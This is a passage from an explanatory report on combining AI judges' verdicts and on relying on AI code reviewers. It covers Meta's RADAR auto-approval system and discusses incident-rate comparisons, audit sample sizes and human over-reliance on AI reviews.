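| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
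| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote on three benchmarks but was 15 points worse on the two PKU benchmarks. That could happen if a group of judges shared a bias and the method gave them extra weight for agreeing. CARE beat both methods on every benchmark, though it was still wrong on 19% to 44% of items. CARE also reduced how often the panel accepted empty responses, from 67% to zero for "Thought process:" but only from 56% to 37% for "Solution".

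CARE runs without labels and, by default, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality. If most judges strongly prefer confident, detailed findings, that preference could be the strongest factor, and CARE would mistake it for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking this choice against a small set of human-rated examples. That would be sensible for code review, where nobody has yet shown that the default is right.

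### Asking the same judge ten times

Running one judge repeatedly is an easy way to get more votes, but the extra votes add little information. Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 verdicts by having their seven models judge 250 answers ten times each under three sets of instructions. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts by the same model on the same item, after allowing for whether the answer is correct. N verdicts are then worth

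N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. At a ρ of 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.2 and a million are worth 1.25. On the easier question set, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.1 and 1.8.

The standard model assumes that ρ is zero, so a judge that repeats the same mistake ten times looks reliable, as A and B did. In all 42 combinations of AI model, instructions and question set, the standard model underestimated the judge's total error rate (the false-acceptance rate plus the false-rejection rate), by a median of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels.

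Zhang and Martinez's beta-binomial model gives each item its own chance of acceptance. These chances vary around one average for valid items and another for invalid ones, and ρ determines how widely they vary. Estimating ρ as well raises the minimum number of verdicts per item from three to five in nearly all cases. On the easier set, the beta-binomial model's intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the true value about 90% of the time. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with four for the standard model, so although they represent the uncertainty better, they are rarely useful.

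The new model is also less accurate when ρ is high. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25%, it underestimated the rate by about 10 points at a ρ of 0.75 and 19 points at 0.90, even with ten verdicts per item. Many of the real judges had a ρ in that range. The model handles only repeated verdicts by one judge, so it doesn't correct for errors that different AI models share.

When Zhang and Martinez labelled 10% of the items, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 points to 3 for judges that did better than chance, and from 27 to 4 for the others. These gains are probably larger than a team would get in practice, because Zhang and Martinez chose labelled items with nearly the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the whole set, which a team can't do without already knowing the answers. The labels also didn't help the model tell which individual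 items were valid.

### Small sets and single findings

Dawid and Skene's method needs a lot of data when judges give ratings instead of yes-or-no votes. On a five-point scale, it must estimate 25 rates for each judge, one for every combination of true and reported rating. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) describes each judge with five numbers. One measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the other four mark where the judge moves from one rating to the next. AGORA estimates these numbers without human labels and gives more weight to judges whose ratings respond more strongly to quality.

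Ahn tested five judges on summaries, dialogue and translations. The table shows the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings for samples of 50 items.

| | Average score | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translations | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. AGORA beat Dawid and Skene's method in at least 83% of 30 randomly chosen five-judge panels on each benchmark with 50 items. AGORA is more useful when some judges are very bad. When Ahn added up to eight judges that rated summaries at random, the simple average's correlation fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed above 0.54.

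AGORA would suit severity ratings better than verdicts on whether findings are valid. Those verdicts have only two possible answers, so both methods need two numbers per judge and AGORA loses its main advantage. AGORA also doesn't account for shared errors, which Ahn leaves to future work. Judges that agree for the wrong reasons would still gain weight, and a judge like C would lose weight. A team would need labels to detect this and to turn the combined scores into a precision figure.

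Ba and colleagues' method accepts the panel's majority vote and gives each decision a risk score to estimate which are most likely to be wrong. The score is higher when the panel is undecided or when a judge's confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers would predict. Where data are available, it also rises if verdicts change with the order of the two answers or the wording of the instructions. This last signal can expose some mistakes that the judges agree on, because a unanimous verdict may still depend on the wording.

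| Benchmark | Majority wrong, all items | Majority wrong, least risky half |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34% | 20% |
| LLMBar | 37% | 24% |
| MMLU | 23% | 6% |
| LLMEval² | 21% | 16% |
| HaluEval | 19% | 8% |

A team could accept the least risky half of the votes and have people check the rest. The score ranks decisions by risk without labels, but the team would need labels to find out whether the error rate in the accepted half is closer to 6% or 24%. That half could still include mistakes that all the judges make confidently, regardless of the wording.

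### Where a few labels help most

People can test for shared errors by labelling findings where the estimates make a strong prediction. In the example with the shared blind spot, A and B accept 223 findings that C rejects. By the estimates, over 99% of these are valid, but only about 41 (18%) actually are. If people checked a random 20, they would expect nearly all to be valid but find only about four. This would take about five hours at 15 minutes per finding and would leave little doubt that A and B share a blind spot.

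The team should also check a random sample of findings that every judge accepts, since disagreements can't reveal a mistake that the whole panel makes. The people checking need to be able to open other files and run the code, or they may make the same mistakes as the judges.

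## Meta's RADAR: relying on a reviewer that approves changes by itself

Most of the AI reviewers described so far leave the decision about a change to people. Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves some changes and merges them with no human review. Meta used to require a review of every change, "without exception" (Meta, 2022). Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that reviewers could no longer keep up. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the amount of code people merged per change roughly doubled.

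### How RADAR chooses and checks changes

RADAR relies on a risk score from a machine-learning model, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a serious fault in live software. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta trained such models on past changes that had caused severe faults. RADAR accepts only changes whose score falls below a threshold, which depends on where the change came from.

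| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rule | None | People approve the rule once |
| AI agent following a saved set of instructions (a "runbook") | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks on an approved list | No incidents and few reverts in the past 60 days; a daily limit |
| Person | Safest 5% | Suitable role and experience; automated checks in order |

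Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. RADAR also excludes open-source code and code that falls under financial-reporting rules.

An AI reviewer then reads the code of every change except the fixed-rule ones. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as a suspected bug or security hole. It approves only if every part of the change is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes that score 8 or higher contain a bug. Changes from bots merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. If a person wrote the change, RADAR may let the author merge it before human review, or waive the review if the change passes stricter checks.

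### One-fiftieth of the incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted (undid) the changes RADAR merged at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common. Adams and colleagues publish these ratios but not the rates themselves.

The one-fiftieth figure covers the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. If all the incidents came from changes it merged, the incident rate among merged changes was about 1.6 times higher, or one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

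A bigger problem is that RADAR takes the safest changes. With a base rate b of serious bugs and a recall r, the incident rate is roughly b·(1 − r). A low incident rate can come from a good reviewer or from changes that had few bugs to begin with, as this invented example shows.

| | RADAR's changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Changes with a serious bug | 8 | 1,000 |
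| Reviewer's recall | 50% | 80% |
| Bugs that get through | 4 | 200 |

RADAR's incident rate here is one-fiftieth of the rate for changes that people reviewed, even though RADAR misses half of the serious bugs and people miss only a fifth. RADAR let through four serious bugs, and people reviewing the same changes would have let through fewer than two.

Selecting changes by risk score can create a large gap in incident rates, even if the same people review everything. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so the flagged changes have an incident rate 13.5 times as high. RADAR uses different thresholds, but it also has other filters. Much of what its AI reviewer approves, such as new comments or formatting, is very unlikely to break anything. Meta can also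 permanently bar a runbook from RADAR if it causes an incident, and later changes from that runbook count towards the non-RADAR group.

Incidents also reveal only some bugs. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that an incident's cause is hard to find when several changes merge close together. Other bugs take months to appear. At its peak rate of 25,000 reviews a day, RADAR would reach its total number of reviews in about three weeks, so many of its changes may have been in use only briefly when Meta counted the incidents.

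Meta had experts examine the incidents. A footnote in the paper appears to say that the experts thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Their opinion is more relevant than the ratio, but they were judging with hindsight and presumably knew that RADAR had approved the changes.

### What would be a fair comparison?

Meta could randomly assign each change that meets the eligibility rules and the risk threshold to either the AI reviewer or a person. Both groups would contain about the same share of bugs. This seems feasible, because Girish Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) tested a different risk-based review tool at Meta and call for randomised trials of such tools.

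If one group had one incident per 10,000 changes and the other had half as many, the trial would need about 470,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At RADAR's peak rate, that would take a little over five weeks.

Few companies have that many changes. A smaller company could take one random sample of eligible changes approved by the AI and another of those approved by people, mix them, and have experienced developers review them without knowing who approved each change. Comparing the share of changes with serious defects in each sample would show whose approvals are safer, provided that the AI and the people were given similar changes to review.

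### An approval leaves nothing to check

A developer who gets a comment about a crash can look at the line and see whether the crash is possible. An approval doesn't identify a line to look at, so the only way to check it is to review the whole change again, which is the work the approval was meant to save.

An AI reviewer gives the same approval whether it examined sound code or failed to recognise a bug. A log of what the reviewer read wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two cases, because in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, AI agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but reported the bug in only 56.2%. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the code author's description both said what the condition was supposed to do.

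Some systems give reasons for approving a change. Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a model that labels changes as high or low risk and quotes lines of code as evidence. Low-risk changes can merge without human review. The quotations let a reader check that a change affects only, say, a colour, but they don't show that the change has no bugs.

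The value of an approval depends on how often the reviewer misses bugs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches. On average, they rejected about 9% of the correct ones.

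About 17% of Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. If the reviewer rejected 9% of correct patches at every setting, 9% of the patches it approved would be wrong at the most careful setting and 15% at the least careful. Someone who saw only the approval couldn't tell which rate applied. The true miss rates may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the stricter test may check something the original issue didn't require.

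### Do people look less carefully?

People may rely on a machine's verdict and look less for problems themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 46% of surveyed developers often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They had strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but not for this one.

The best experimental evidence comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, who asked 29 developers to review programs with planted problems. For some reviews, the developers started from a GPT-4 review that named 42% of the problems on average. Their final reviews named a median of 50%, the same as without the AI review. If they had searched as well as they did without the AI and added what it found, they would have named about 71%, assuming the two searches were independent.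 Instead, they mostly stayed on the lines the AI had flagged. A current model would name more of the problems than GPT-4 did, but developers might then search even less.

Passing automated checks may have a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it failed the checks, but when it passed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. The problem extends to written requirements, where novices in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) were less accurate at detecting flaws when they had ChatGPT's help.

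Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. This pattern suggests that reviewers became less careful, but the agents may have improved instead, and the study did not measure code quality.

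*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests. Reviews started by AI agents were faster in some projects, but most combinations of human and AI reviewers showed more warning signs of poor review. One sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. An AI that reviews everything always meets this condition, so the result is weak evidence that quality fell.

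None of these studies showed people an AI's approval and measured whether they then missed more bugs. A team could test this by giving reviewers changes with known bugs and showing the approval to a random half of the reviewers.

### Auditing approvals

A team can estimate how many bad changes get through by having people review a random sample of approvals as if nobody had reviewed them before. Suppose they check 300 and find no serious defect. If a share p of all approvals had one, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, or about 5% when p is 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of approvals contain a serious defect. This is the rule of three, the same 3/n limit that applies to a clean sample of findings. The limit rises to about 1.6% if the 300 checks find one defect, and about 2.1% if they find two.

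This 1% is the share of approvals that are bad, so it doesn't show what share of bad changes the reviewer catches. If only 0.1% of changes contain a serious defect, a reviewer that approves everything has a 74% chance of passing the audit with no defects found. A clean audit of low-risk changes is therefore good evidence that few approvals are bad but poor evidence that the reviewer can find bugs. To measure how well it finds them, the team needs changes with known bugs, like those OpenAI planted for CriticGPT.

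A 1% limit is also loose for a system as large as RADAR, because it would allow more than 3,300 serious defects among the 331,720 merged changes. Showing that fewer than one approval in 10,000 is bad would take 30,000 clean checks, or 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 75 hours for 300 checks.

Auditors will miss some defects too. If they notice only half, the limit from 300 clean checks is 2% instead of 1%. RADAR's delay before merging bots' changes would be a good time for these checks, because people could still stop a bad change.

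### When an audit goes out of date

An audit applies to one version of the reviewer and one mix of changes. Between February and July 2026, the recall of the best Claude model in Yang and colleagues' benchmark rose from 47.7% to 71.9%. But some upgrades came with regressions of up to 8.9%, meaning bugs that the old model had found and the new one missed. A prompt asking for more comprehensive reviews raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by about five points but made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5, so a prompt may not have the same effect after a team changes models.

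A single setting can greatly change how many wrong patches a reviewer accepts. In Shen and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of wrong patches at high effort and 67% at low effort.

An audit can also become obsolete when the codebase or the eligibility rules change. Meta relaxed one of RADAR's risk thresholds from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Suppose an earlier audit had shown that under 1% of approvals were bad. If half of all approvals then came from the newly eligible changes, and 3% of those were bad, the overall rate could be as high as 2%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but they report only overall ratios, not incident rates before and after Meta relaxed the threshold.

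A team should therefore record the model, prompt, settings and eligibility rules with each audit, and repeat the audit when any of them changes. Rerunning the reviewer on a fixed set of known bugs takes less work than an audit and can detect some regressions early.

### The case for relying on RADAR anyway

METR's study showed that human reviewers are also inconsistent, and few teams have measured theirs. Voss cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which people approved 64.7% of pull requests without leaving a comment. Those approvals are as hard to check as an AI's. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, people alone catch 50% of the bugs because half of the bugs selected were ones that people had caught. It would be unfair to reject an AI reviewer because its miss rate is unknown while trusting people whose miss rates are also unknown. But a person's blind spot affects only the changes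 that person reads, while RADAR's could affect thousands of changes a day.

Waiting for human review also has drawbacks. Meta found that slow reviews correlated with dissatisfaction among engineers. Meta (2025) reports that during a major partner event in 2024, it used risk scores to allow more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would have held up, with minimal effect on live software. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes spend 35% less time in review than human-reviewed ones. They also say that the median time to finish a change is "over 330%" lower, which is impossible, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes take several times as long. Part of the difference is probably because RADAR's changes are simpler.

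Suppose a human review uses up 15 minutes of work, counting the harm from delay, and an incident uses up 1,000 hours. Human review is then worthwhile only if it prevents an incident in at least one of every 4,000 changes. If fewer than one in 4,000 of RADAR's merged changes cause an incident, human review would take more time than it saves, even if RADAR's AI reviewer is bad at finding bugs. This calculation leaves out harm that never shows up as an incident, but it means that Meta could justify RADAR without showing that RADAR reviews better than people. Meta would need the incident rate among the changes that RADAR merges, and it has not published that rate.
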